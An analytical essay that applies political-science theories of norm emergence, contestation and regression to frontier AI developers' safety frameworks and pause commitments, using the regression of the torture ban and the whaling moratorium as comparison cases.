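# Norm contestation and the erosion of frontier AI developers' safety commitments

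## Developer safety commitments as a norm

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, a dozen or so of them have published policies on severe or catastrophic risk from their models, generally called safety frameworks. A typical framework covers how the company will test for dangerous abilities (help with building a biological weapon is the usual example), which safeguards it will add if a model has one, and when it will hold the model back. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

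No law required the companies to write the first of these documents, and each company can rewrite its own, as several have. Calling a rewrite a retreat assumes that people outside the company also held an expectation about how developers of such models should behave. Political scientists who study international norms have terms for such expectations and for how they spread.

### What a norm is

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reports general agreement that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The identity might be "state", "doctor" or, here, "frontier developer". Norms differ from other rules in a quality that Finnemore and Sikkink call "oughtness". People who share a norm judge those who keep it and those who don't, so an observer can recognise a breach by the disapproval that follows. Conformity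 brings praise or, where everyone takes the norm for granted, no reaction.

A law differs from a norm in that a state makes it and can punish people who break it, even if they never accepted it. A contract binds the parties who signed it and gives the injured party a remedy. In its first RSP, Anthropic (2023) undertook to use its contracts with the firms that distribute its models to hold those firms to the same or similar safety measures, but the RSP itself was a public statement with no counterparty. A habit is only a regularity. If a company that always releases models on a Tuesday releases one on a Friday, people may be surprised, but nobody thinks it has done wrong. These categories overlap over time, since legislatures can turn a norm into law (some now require safety frameworks) and long practice can make following a norm nearly automatic.

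The evidence that a norm exists is indirect and comes mostly from how people justify breaking it. When the United States wanted to keep using land mines in South Korea, it explained at length why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as a sign that American officials recognised the emerging norm against mines, because without the norm there would have been nothing to justify. For the same reason, Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish between whether a norm exists and whether it is followed. A company that breaks a norm can still confirm that it exists by the way the company defends itself.

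### The life cycle, and where it stops

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages, which they illustrate mainly with women's suffrage and the laws of war. The first is emergence, which begins with people who want a new norm, whom they call norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, usually through an organisation and usually against an older idea of what is proper. Writing the norm into specific rules helps because it settles what counts as a violation.

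A norm reaches a tipping point when enough actors have adopted it that others begin to follow without much domestic pressure. In the empirical studies, this rarely happened before about a third of all states had adopted the norm, though nobody had a theory of why. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, eighty-two years after the Seneca Falls Convention opened the American campaign, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines by May 1997, and 124 had backed the Ottawa treaty by that December. It also matters which states adopt the norm. Critical states are those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, and for land mines these were the states that made or used them. Not every critical state has to adopt the norm, however. The United States refused the treaty after first supporting a ban, and the ban still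 spread.

The cascade follows the tipping point. States that have adopted the norm, together with campaigners and international organisations, press the rest to adopt it through praise, censure, monitoring and sometimes sanctions. Governments give way because they want legitimacy at home and abroad and want to show that they belong, and because their leaders care what others think of them. The last stage is internalisation, when people stop debating the norm. Few now debate whether women should vote, for example. Internalisation happens largely through professional training and repetition.

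In the model, progress is not inevitable. Many norms never reach the tipping point, and a newer norm may have to displace an established one. But the sequence ends at internalisation, with no stage in which a norm that has spread loses ground. Later scholars added one. *Death to Norms* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, credits Ryder McKeown with extending the model to "norm regress", and *Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi, 2019) makes norm regression a fourth stage.

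### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The law firm Jones Day described them as non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers catastrophic risk and other topics such as watermarks, bias and research on cancer and climate. To address catastrophic risk, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks and to models that might copy themselves. They also promised to publish reports on the safety evaluations for each significant new release, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers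 needed to run a model.

The commitments were narrow in scope. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The commitments set no level of danger that would require extra safeguards, and no company promised to stop development. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

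Two months later, Anthropic alone added thresholds and a duty to stop, in its RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic drew on a scheme that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, were developing. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level pairs a description of what a model can do with measures that Anthropic must have in place. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever a model reached a level before the required measures were in place.

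The third text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), turned a version of this into a collective commitment. The two governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that sixteen organisations had agreed to it. All seven of the White House companies signed, along with IBM, xAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

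That wording is strong, but the conditions around it are loose. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses whether its own model has crossed them. The signatories can also change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the change and their reasons.

Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published frameworks as of March 2025: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. It left out similar documents published by IBM and Samsung. The count was still twelve when METR updated the report in December 2025. Six of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, are not on the list.

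### One commitment, from threshold to pause

The 2023 RSP shows most clearly how a commitment of the form "if the model can do X, we must do Y" was supposed to work.

A model counted as ASL-3 if it met either of two criteria. The first was a judgement that access to the model would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. The second was success at 50% of a listed set of tasks, which together tested whether the model could begin to acquire resources and survive without human help. Abilities that someone could bring out with further work, for less than 1% of the original training cost, also counted.

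To catch dangerous capabilities early, Anthropic planned to test a model in training every time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that the model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so if a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of T, the tests should give a warning at T/6. In the worst case, the model would be just under T/6 at one test and reach almost 4 × T/6, or two thirds of T, by the next, when training would stop. This calculation holds only if capabilities grow smoothly with compute and the tests reveal everything the model can do, and Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities.

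If a test trips and the ASL-3 security measures are ready, Anthropic switches them on and continues training. The measures must be good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. If the measures are not ready, training pauses while staff check whether the model is really close to the threshold. If they conclude that the test was too cautious, they write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model is close, training stays paused until the security is in place. If the model has already passed the threshold, Anthropic immediately locks down the weights and senior executives meet to consider deleting them. Before release, world-class experts must also spend many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and fail.

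The weak point is that Anthropic's own staff decide whether the alarm was genuine while an expensive training run stands idle. The company did, however, promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

### Four duties

Developers' safety commitments are better assessed separately than as a single "safety norm". They consist of four duties: to publish a framework, to test models and disclose the results, to match safeguards to capability thresholds, and to stop if the safeguards are inadequate. A pause commitment puts the last duty in writing. Finnemore and Sikkink warn against a similar lumping together in their own field, where scholars speak of sovereignty or slavery as one norm although each was a bundle of norms that changed over time.

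| Duty | White House, July 2023 | Anthropic's RSP, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | METR's count of twelve frameworks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | No | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| Test and disclose | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 set out when or how often to test |
| Match safeguards to thresholds | No | Yes | Yes | 9 have capability thresholds |
| Stop if safeguards are inadequate | No | Yes | Yes, "in the extreme" | 9 on deployment, 8 on development |

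The duties emerged at different times, and some companies hold only some of them. By December 2025 only six of the twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Naver, Amazon and xAI had them for deployment alone, Magic and Nvidia for development alone, and Cohere for neither. These figures, from METR, cover written policies, which may differ from what companies do. Written commitments to stop became slightly more common during 2025, with one more company in December than in March having conditions for halting deployment, and one more for halting development. That trend changed in 2026, when Anthropic removed its unconditional pause commitment, while laws were making the duty to publish firmer.

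### Whether a revisable promise can belong to a norm

It is fair to object that these commitments are not a norm, since a rule that the bound party may rewrite looks more like a statement of current intentions. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) "unilaterally". Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within the company's governance. The first version also allowed the company to loosen the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

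The objection holds for the RSP itself but is weaker against the expectation behind it, which Anthropic does not control. METR says it introduced the concept of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic acted as a norm entrepreneur when it wrote, in the same statement that called the RSP unilateral, that it would like all frontier developers to adopt them. The Seoul summit then provided a platform where sixteen companies publicly accepted the expectation. The law firm Freshfields reported in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that 27 countries and the European Union also agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds. If Anthropic amends its policy, it changes what it has promised, but other companies, governments and outside observers can still judge the amendment by what they think a frontier developer owes. The Seoul requirement to publish reasons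 for a change makes sense only if others are entitled to those reasons.

People have also disapproved when developers broke their promises. At the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, relayed a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, and asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough. The government replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". This disapproval was mild, came more from journalists than from governments, and concerned testing. It does not establish that anyone would have reacted more sharply to a company that failed to stop.

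Companies may have signed to help their reputations or put off regulation. Finnemore and Sikkink would not count that against the norm, since on their account conformity can be self-interested and the wish for approval helps drive a cascade. The harder problem is that their model concerns states. No published study appears to have applied it to AI developers, so placing the commitments within it is an argument by analogy. The one-third rule is hard to apply because there is no settled list of frontier developers, but the idea of a critical adopter fits better. A norm against releasing dangerously capable models fails if the companies able to build them stay out, and by early 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft. On that evidence, the duty to publish had probably entered its cascade. The duty to stop had fewer adherents and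 had not been publicly tested, so it was still much closer to emergence.

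## Disputing how a norm applies and disputing the norm itself

A company that skips a promised safety test might say that the test did not suit its new model, or it might argue that developers should never have had to run such tests. In both cases the company openly disagrees with what others expect of it, which researchers on international norms call contestation. *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) follows the political scientist Antje Wiener in defining contestation as the open questioning of norms and institutions in discourse. A company that says only that the test was unsuitable still accepts that it should run one.

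Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, built a theory on this difference. In applicatory contestation, people accept a norm but dispute whether it covers a particular situation or what it requires there. In validity contestation, originally called "justificatory", people dispute whether the norm is right at all. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch (2017), in *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed*, give the example of cheap copies of patented HIV drugs. Most challengers of the patent rules wanted a wider exemption for countries in a health emergency, so they were disputing how the rules applied. A critic who denied that such patents should exist would have disputed the rules' validity.

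### Why the kind of dispute matters

Earlier scholars tended to expect contestation to have one kind of effect. Ryder McKeown, who extended Finnemore and Sikkink's model to norm regress, argued that a norm loses some force whenever someone publicly challenges it, even if its defenders recover most of the loss. Wiener argued that contestation could strengthen a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann objected that neither approach could explain when a dispute would weaken a norm and when it would strengthen it.

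In their own account, a norm binds mainly because the people it addresses accept the obligation, and only secondarily because someone enforces it. A single breach therefore need not harm the norm, and may even strengthen it if others condemn the breach. A norm is stable as long as people still describe breaches as breaches and compliance stays fairly high.

A dispute about application leaves this acceptance in place. Nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, and someone who argues that the rule does not cover one case still accepts that it covers others. Settling the argument also makes the norm more precise. Under the responsibility to protect, which UN members adopted in 2005, states must protect their people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states must step in if one fails badly. When a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and the junta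 refused foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the norm, but other governments rejected his reading. Afterwards it was clearer that natural disasters fall outside the norm unless the government itself is responsible for mass harm to its people.

A validity dispute challenges whether actors should accept the norm at all. As more actors doubt that the obligation is right, more of them ignore it and fewer condemn those who do, until people no longer see ignoring it as a violation.

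Disputes over how a norm applies can have the same result if they never end. Unless the norm's meaning is settled from time to time, at least provisionally, nobody can say with confidence what would violate it, and critics have no definite standard to hold an offender to.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's main example of a norm in trouble is the ban on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium in 1982, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. Many of the disputes concerned its exemptions for aboriginal and scientific hunting. The Makah, an indigenous people in the United States, applied for a licence although industrial whaling had emptied their coastal waters of whales and kept them from hunting for 70 years. Japan worked hard to show that its scientific hunts were legal, and neither Japan nor the Makah denied that the ban was binding.

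During the 1990s, however, whaling states increasingly argued that hunting plentiful species was legitimate, and several Caribbean and African governments came to reject the ban openly. Opponents of the ban attacked it as a Western decision about what the rest of the world may eat. In 2006 the whaling states and their allies passed the commission's first pro-whaling resolution since 1982. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame the shift partly on aggressive campaigning against whalers, including threats of sanctions and attacks on ships, and partly on the lack of any body that could rule on disputes.

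The whaling case supports only half of the predicted sequence. By 2013, acceptance of the ban on commercial whaling had fallen a long way, but compliance had not collapsed. Norway had resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, but together they caught only 516 minke whales in 2012.

The link between validity disputes and decline is also only a tendency. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a challenge to a norm's core can strengthen the norm if enough others respond by defending it.

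Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes about how a norm applies when the norm is vague than when it is precise, and more over duties to act than over duties to refrain. By that reasoning, a developer's duties to test its models and to match safeguards to thresholds should lead to frequent argument about which tests to run and which safeguards to use, and such argument is not in itself a sign of decline. The duty to stop is a duty to refrain, so it should be easier to apply, but in practice it depends on a vague judgement that the safeguards are inadequate.

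### Contestation as a source of legitimacy

Wiener views contestation more favourably. Politicians, civil servants and lawyers trained in different traditions understand the same norm differently, so its meaning is never fixed. People who challenge a norm begin to discuss its basic claims and may come to accept it as their own. On this account, a norm that nobody is allowed to question lacks the legitimacy that open argument could give it.

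Wiener argues that contestation is useful only in institutions that give everyone affected equal access to the argument, and among people who have dealt with one another over a long period. Without such institutions, the stronger group may impose its interpretation of the norm, or the conflict may deepen. Another political scientist, Clifford Bob, doubts that institutions can help much. In his account of the battles over gay rights and gun control, the two sides hold irreconcilable values, and the losers keep fighting.

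Wiener agrees with Deitelhoff and Zimmermann about most disputes over how a norm applies, but they disagree about how much contestation a norm can withstand. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann criticize Wiener for warning of "too much" contestation without saying where the threshold lies. They place it at the point where people move from disputing how the norm applies to disputing whether it is valid.

AI developers largely fail to meet Wiener's condition. The Seoul commitments left each company to interpret its own framework and created no body where governments, rivals and the public could dispute that interpretation on equal terms. Public argument may still clarify a framework, but Wiener's account gives less reason to expect the result to be legitimate.

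### Six norm disputes compared

The broadest test of the hypothesis is *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), which compares four contemporary cases (the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium and the duty to prosecute international crimes) with two historical ones (privateering and the transatlantic slave trade). Norms were likely to weaken when challengers contested the validity of the norms' core claims, but held up when challengers contested only how the norms applied, provided that the dispute did not become permanent.

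In the contemporary cases, states turned to validity contestation, and norms weakened, when they thought that international institutions treated them unfairly. In the historical cases, the relative power of the challengers mattered instead. Six cases are too few to say how general either explanation is, and all six concern norms for states. For AI developers, power looks more relevant. A developer interprets its own framework, so it has little basis for complaining that an outside court has misread it, and each of the leading developers is a critical adopter of the norm.

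Lesch and colleagues trace the dispute over the duty to prosecute in more detail. The Rome Statute, adopted in 1998 and in force since 2002, requires states to prosecute genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. If a state cannot or will not do so, the International Criminal Court (ICC) steps in. A member state, the UN Security Council or the court's own prosecutor can start an investigation. The Security Council can also suspend one for twelve months at a time for the sake of peace, although some of the Council's members do not belong to the court.

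African governments had helped negotiate the statute and bring it into force quickly. The court's first cases came from Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic, which had asked it to investigate crimes on their own territory.

Lesch and colleagues classified complaints about double standards or particular prosecutions as applicatory contestation. They counted a statement as validity contestation if it exempted certain groups from the norm, ranked another norm such as peace or sovereignty above prosecution, or rejected the duty or the court outright, for example as colonialist.

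The dispute began in 2005, when the UN Security Council referred the violence in Darfur to the International Criminal Court. Sudan, which was not a member, called the court an instrument of power politics, but very few other African governments joined in. More did after the prosecutor sought a warrant in 2008 for Sudan's sitting president, Omar al-Bashir. The prosecutor also pursued six Kenyans over violence after the 2007 election that killed at least 1,200 people. Two of the six, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, became president and deputy president in 2013.

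At first the African Union (AU) and the affected governments used the procedures open to them. The AU asked the Security Council to suspend the Darfur investigation, arguing that it was harming peace efforts, but the council only took note of the request. A similar request over Kenya also failed. Kenya and the AU then proposed that the UN General Assembly be allowed to grant a suspension if the Security Council did not act, but they could not win a majority of the court's members. The court made one concession by no longer requiring the Kenyan defendants to be present throughout their trials.

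The objections spread and became more radical. In 2009 the AU decided that its members should not cooperate in arresting al-Bashir, and he travelled abroad more than 75 times after his indictment. Ethiopia called the court a political instrument aimed at Africans, and Sudan rejected it altogether. The AU eventually called on its members to leave the court. Burundi left in 2017, while The Gambia and South Africa announced that they would withdraw but then reversed their decisions. In 2014 the AU adopted a protocol for an African criminal chamber that would protect sitting heads of state from prosecution, but a decade later no signatory had ratified it.

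Sudan and Kenya had an obvious interest in escaping prosecution, but self-interest explains less well why governments that faced no investigation supported them. Lesch and colleagues attribute that support to frustration with a hierarchy in which African members had little influence. By contrast, the American challenge to the torture prohibition, which went before a less hierarchical committee, did not spread.

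Lesch and colleagues offer the comparison as an illustration that still needs testing. The shift from disputing the norm's application to disputing its validity was also not entirely clear-cut. The AU's first request already appealed to peace in Darfur, and an argument that peace must always come before prosecution would have contested the norm's validity from the start.

### Four ways a dispute can end

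While Deitelhoff and Zimmermann classify what people say during a dispute, Stimmer's *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (2025) classifies how disputes end. She divides an argument about a norm into a frame (the norm that a speaker cites as justification) and a claim (the action that the speaker thinks should follow). In *The Politics of International Norms*, Stimmer illustrates this with the Falkland Islands, whose people voted in 2013 to remain a British territory. Britain cited the right to self-determination and claimed that other countries should respect the vote. Argentina cited its own sovereignty over the islands and claimed that the vote was invalid.

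The parties can agree or disagree about each part, which gives four endings.

| | Agreement on the justification | Disagreement on the justification |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement on the action** | Clarification | Neglect |
| **Disagreement on the action** | Recognition | Impasse |

The dispute over HIV drugs ended in clarification when the United States dropped its case against Brazil and the Doha Declaration confirmed that HIV/AIDS was a public health crisis in which governments could license copies of patented medicines. An argument over people on a UN terrorism sanctions list ended in recognition, with the Security Council and the European Court of Justice agreeing that listed people had some right to due process but disagreeing about whether an ombudsperson or a court should hear them.

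Neglect is less stable. In 2011 the Security Council set up a no-fly zone over Libya, but its members did not agree on why. China reaffirmed its commitment to sovereignty and pointed to Libya's special circumstances, which left it free to argue differently about the next crisis. The joint action therefore set no clear precedent. The dispute over Kosovo has remained at an impasse because the United States and Russia disagree about both whether Kosovo is a special case and whether it is a state.

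Stimmer argues that agreement on the justification for an action stabilises a norm more than agreement on the action itself, because it limits what the parties can plausibly demand next time. For example, when the United States sought a general exemption from the ICC for its soldiers on peacekeeping missions, other members of the Security Council replied that the Rome Statute allowed only a one-year suspension, case by case. Once the United States had accepted that article as the relevant rule, it tried to interpret it as allowing automatic renewal, but failed and had to settle for one year.

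The same reasoning applies to developers that act alike for different reasons. Suppose one company withholds a model because its safeguards are inadequate and another withholds a similar model because it costs too much to run. Stimmer would call this case neglect. The second company has accepted no duty that would restrain it if running the model became cheap.

Stimmer's scheme also separates disputes about norms from disputes about facts. After a chemical attack in Syria in 2017, Russia denied that the Syrian government was responsible but did not dispute the ban on chemical weapons. Likewise, a developer that denies its model has reached a threshold may be arguing only about evidence. Stimmer designed the scheme for well-established international law in concrete cases and warns that it may be less useful in abstract debates. Developers' commitments are much newer and mostly voluntary, so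 her four endings fit them only loosely.

### Where the distinction is hard to draw

Stimmer expects that opponents of a norm will rarely deny outright that it exists, since they usually do better by citing norms that their audience already accepts. Lesch and colleagues warn that applicatory contestation can therefore conceal a more fundamental challenge or gradually hollow out a norm. For example, they cite how conservative American administrations have used the language of human rights to challenge women's reproductive rights. This is covert validity contestation, a challenge to a norm's core presented as a reading of the norm. Because it is easier than open rejection, a lack of open rejection is weak evidence that people accept the norm.

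Sometimes there is no argument to classify. Stimmer uses the term covert exceptionalism for cases in which an actor professes a norm while trying to hide conduct that is hard to reconcile with it, as when the Bush administration denied that the United States tortured prisoners. A developer could do the same by releasing an untested model while leaving its testing promise on its website. The distinction between application and validity concerns what people say, so when a breach is silent, other people's reactions are more informative. Stimmer argues that if others know of the breach and keep quiet, their silence weakens the norm. If they object, the company will probably have to justify the breach, and that justification can then be classified.

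Reinterpretation is the hardest problem because a narrower norm covers fewer situations but may also win over actors who would have refused a wider one. The international commission that proposed the responsibility to protect in 2001 wanted it to cover a wider range of situations, including natural disasters. The version that UN members adopted by consensus in 2005 covered only four kinds of atrocity. Stimmer accepts that narrowing can strengthen a norm in this way, but not if it removes the norm's core, which she defines as the applications that people have consistently agreed on. That definition is hard to use for the duty to stop, because developers had rarely had to apply the duty in public and few agreed applications existed. The best available guide to the duty's core is the text that companies accepted at Seoul.

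### Three questions for a developer's statement

Three questions can help classify what a developer says about its commitments. They combine the definitions above with Stimmer's idea of a core. No published study has tested them on developers.

- **Does the speaker accept the core claim?** For the duty to stop, the core claim is that a company should not develop or deploy a model whose dangers its safeguards cannot adequately contain.
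- **Is the exception bounded?** A bound is a date or condition that ends or limits the exception and that people outside the company could check.
- **Could the norm still forbid anything?** It should be possible to describe a realistic model that the company would like to release and that the norm, as the company reads it, would make it hold back.

A statement that passes on all three counts is applicatory contestation. One that rejects the core claim is open validity contestation. If the company accepts the core claim in words but interprets it so that it could no longer forbid anything, the statement is covert validity contestation. If the norm still forbids something but the exception has no clear limit, the statement is applicatory for now, but statements of this kind are the most likely to turn into the endless dispute that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann warn about.

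Three invented statements show how to apply the questions. In the first, a developer announces: "Our model passed the danger mark on a biology test, but the test mostly measured textbook knowledge. We have published the results and will not release the model until outside experts have run a harder test." The developer accepts that it must not release a dangerous model. It sets aside only one test, and a bad result on the harder one would still block the release. This is applicatory contestation, even if the developer is wrong about the biology test.

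Another developer says, "Companies should not hold back useful technology because of hypothetical disasters. We will release our models when customers want them." This rejects the core claim, so it is open validity contestation. The other two questions barely apply, because the company is not asking for an exception.

The last statement is more conciliatory: "We remain committed to stopping if our safeguards are inadequate. What counts as adequate depends on the benefits of each model and the circumstances of its release, and our leadership will decide." The company accepts the core claim in words, and weighing benefits against risks is not unreasonable in itself. But it names no condition that an outsider could check, and its leadership decides what counts as adequate, so no release could breach the commitment. The statement is therefore covert validity contestation, whether or not the company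 intends this. If the company added that it would hold back any model that outside testers found could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, the commitment would rule out some releases, and the statement would count as applicatory.

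## Norm robustness and norm regression

If a developer rejected the duty to stop, its rivals might do the same, or they might condemn it and hold to the duty more firmly. An observer would have to measure how robust the norm was before and after the rejection to find out which had happened.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann proposed such a measure in 2019 and called it robustness. The handbook entry *Norms* (Dal Mastio and Panizza, 2026) summarises it as the degree to which a norm keeps both its validity (people accept it in argument) and its facticity (it guides what they do). A norm can keep one without the other. *Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) cites a 2014 Amnesty International report that found torture in 141 countries, many of which had ratified the UN treaty against it.

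### Four indicators and a rival measure

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann assess robustness with four indicators:

- Concordance is acceptance of the norm in treaties and in what people say. Schmidt and Sikkink include acceptance of the bodies that monitor the norm.
- Third-party reactions are what others say and do about a violation, from private criticism to sanctions.
- Compliance is the extent to which behaviour matches the norm.
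- Implementation is the extent to which laws and organisations incorporate the norm. Schmidt and Sikkink add that it should lead to enforcement.

Concordance is mainly evidence of acceptance and compliance mainly evidence of practice, while reactions and implementation are evidence of both.

*Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) proposes a narrower measure of norm strength. It defines strength as the extent of collective expectations about a principled idea, and assesses it by international concordance and how far international institutions have taken up the idea. By this measure, holding people legally accountable for past atrocities became a norm in the early 1990s and is now strong. The norm of truth-seeking, meaning official efforts to establish what happened, emerged later and remains weak.

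Norm strength leaves out compliance, which usefully keeps a norm's existence separate from obedience to it. But a norm that everyone endorsed and built institutions for could score highly even if everyone then ignored it. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations (2025)* reports that assessments of robustness vary widely with the concepts behind them and have often led to competing conclusions. If a legislature required developers to publish safety frameworks, for example, the duty to publish would gain strength at once, but it would gain robustness only if companies then published useful frameworks and others objected when they didn't.

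### The United States and torture after 2001

Scholars have debated norm regression mostly over torture, because the United States helped create the ban and then broke it. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture forbids officials to inflict severe pain to obtain information, punish or intimidate. It allows no exceptions, even in an emergency. The United States played a large part in drafting the convention and ratified it in 1994. In 1999 the American government told the UN's Committee against Torture that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture.

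After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kidnapped, secretly detained and tortured suspected terrorists. Schmidt and Sikkink cite estimates that it held at least 119 people and that forty foreign governments helped by assisting in kidnappings, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners on its behalf. In 2002 and 2003, government lawyers defended the policy in what became known as the "torture memos". They argued that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan, redefined torture to allow the methods interrogators preferred, and claimed that the president could override the law. The administration withdrew the memos in 2004, but the abuse continued until late 2007. Officials repeatedly denied that the United States tortured anyone.

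Schmidt and Sikkink classify these arguments as covert validity contestation because the ban's core includes the rule that it has no exceptions. Anyone who claims an exception for terrorists therefore rejects part of the core. The arguments look like applicatory contestation because the lawyers seemed to dispute only which prisoners and methods the ban covered.

For the same reason, it matters whether the duty to stop ever allowed exceptions, and the founding texts differ. The Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model "at all" has no exception for emergencies, but Anthropic's first RSP had a clause for extreme emergencies.

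### McKeown's model and Carpenter's objections

McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, used the American case to explain how an established norm can regress. In his model, regress begins when revisionists use argument and policy to change what people think a norm requires. Senior members of the Bush administration did this by presenting torture as a necessary tool against terrorism. In a passage quoted by Duck of Minerva, McKeown compares their tactics to those of the campaign against land mines, but says the administration turned a humanitarian issue into a security issue.

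If the revisionists succeed, the public comes to see the forbidden practice as normal. McKeown argued that this had happened in the United States, where many people now accepted torture as useful and permissible. He called this a crisis of legitimacy for the norm against torture. Most people worldwide still thought the ban was right, but he warned that further torture by liberal states could cause the same crisis internationally.

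Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote the Duck of Minerva post, welcomed the idea of norm regress but doubted McKeown's evidence for it, which relied heavily on the American public's apathy. Carpenter argued that the ban shapes how states see one another, so the right evidence was how other governments reacted, and that McKeown had no good indicators of that.

Carpenter also found McKeown's account of moral authority unclear. McKeown suggested that a norm can survive violations unless actors with moral authority commit them. But if obeying the norm is part of what makes a state "civilized", a government that tortures may lose its authority without weakening the norm. Carpenter wanted evidence of which effect occurs.

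McKeown's argument also implies that openly claiming a right to break a norm damages it more than breaking it and denying the breach. Carpenter wondered whether campaigners who press a government to clarify its policy might therefore defeat their own purpose. The Seoul commitments raise the same problem, because companies are expected to publish changes to their approach and the reasons for them. By McKeown's logic, a company that secretly ignored its pause commitment would harm the norm less than one that openly removed it. However, if the breach stays secret, no one can defend the norm by objecting to it.

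### How other states responded

Schmidt and Sikkink later gathered much of the evidence that Carpenter had asked for, using the four indicators.

They found no general fall in concordance. The number of countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture rose from more than 120 in 2000 to 162 in 2017, and none had withdrawn. Some of the newer members were less committed. Ten of the forty or so countries that joined after 2000 refused to recognise the committee that monitors the treaty, and four rejected the treaty's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law. But other states also became more willing to object to such reservations. Few had done so before 2000, and twenty-six did afterwards.

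Schmidt and Sikkink began their study of reactions with 251,287 leaked American diplomatic cables, which often record what officials said in private. Dutch officials raised the treatment of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay at every bilateral discussion of human rights for at least a year from August 2002. The European Union as a whole did not issue its first public statement until December 2006, three months after President Bush acknowledged the secret prisons.

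Some reactions caused practical problems for the United States. Concern that prisoners might end up in Guantanamo delayed the deployment of Dutch troops to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years, and Finland put off ratifying an extradition treaty. According to the University of Southern Denmark, several governments ordered secret CIA prisons on their territory to close after the press exposed them, and the agency struggled to find replacements.

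Other governments used the American example as an excuse. Sudan borrowed the category of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its own actions. China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba told the UN in 2007 that the United States had no standing to criticise anyone else's record. Their complaint was self-serving, but it depended on torture being wrong. Schmidt and Sikkink found no state that praised torture or declared the norm dead.

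To measure compliance, they used a dataset of 202 countries that scores torture from 0 (no reports) to 2 (systematic), based on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. The world average had risen mainly between 1981 and 1990, before the American challenge, and was roughly flat after 2000. But the average score of the forty governments that had actively helped the CIA, which had not differed significantly from that of other countries before 2001, rose relative to it afterwards.

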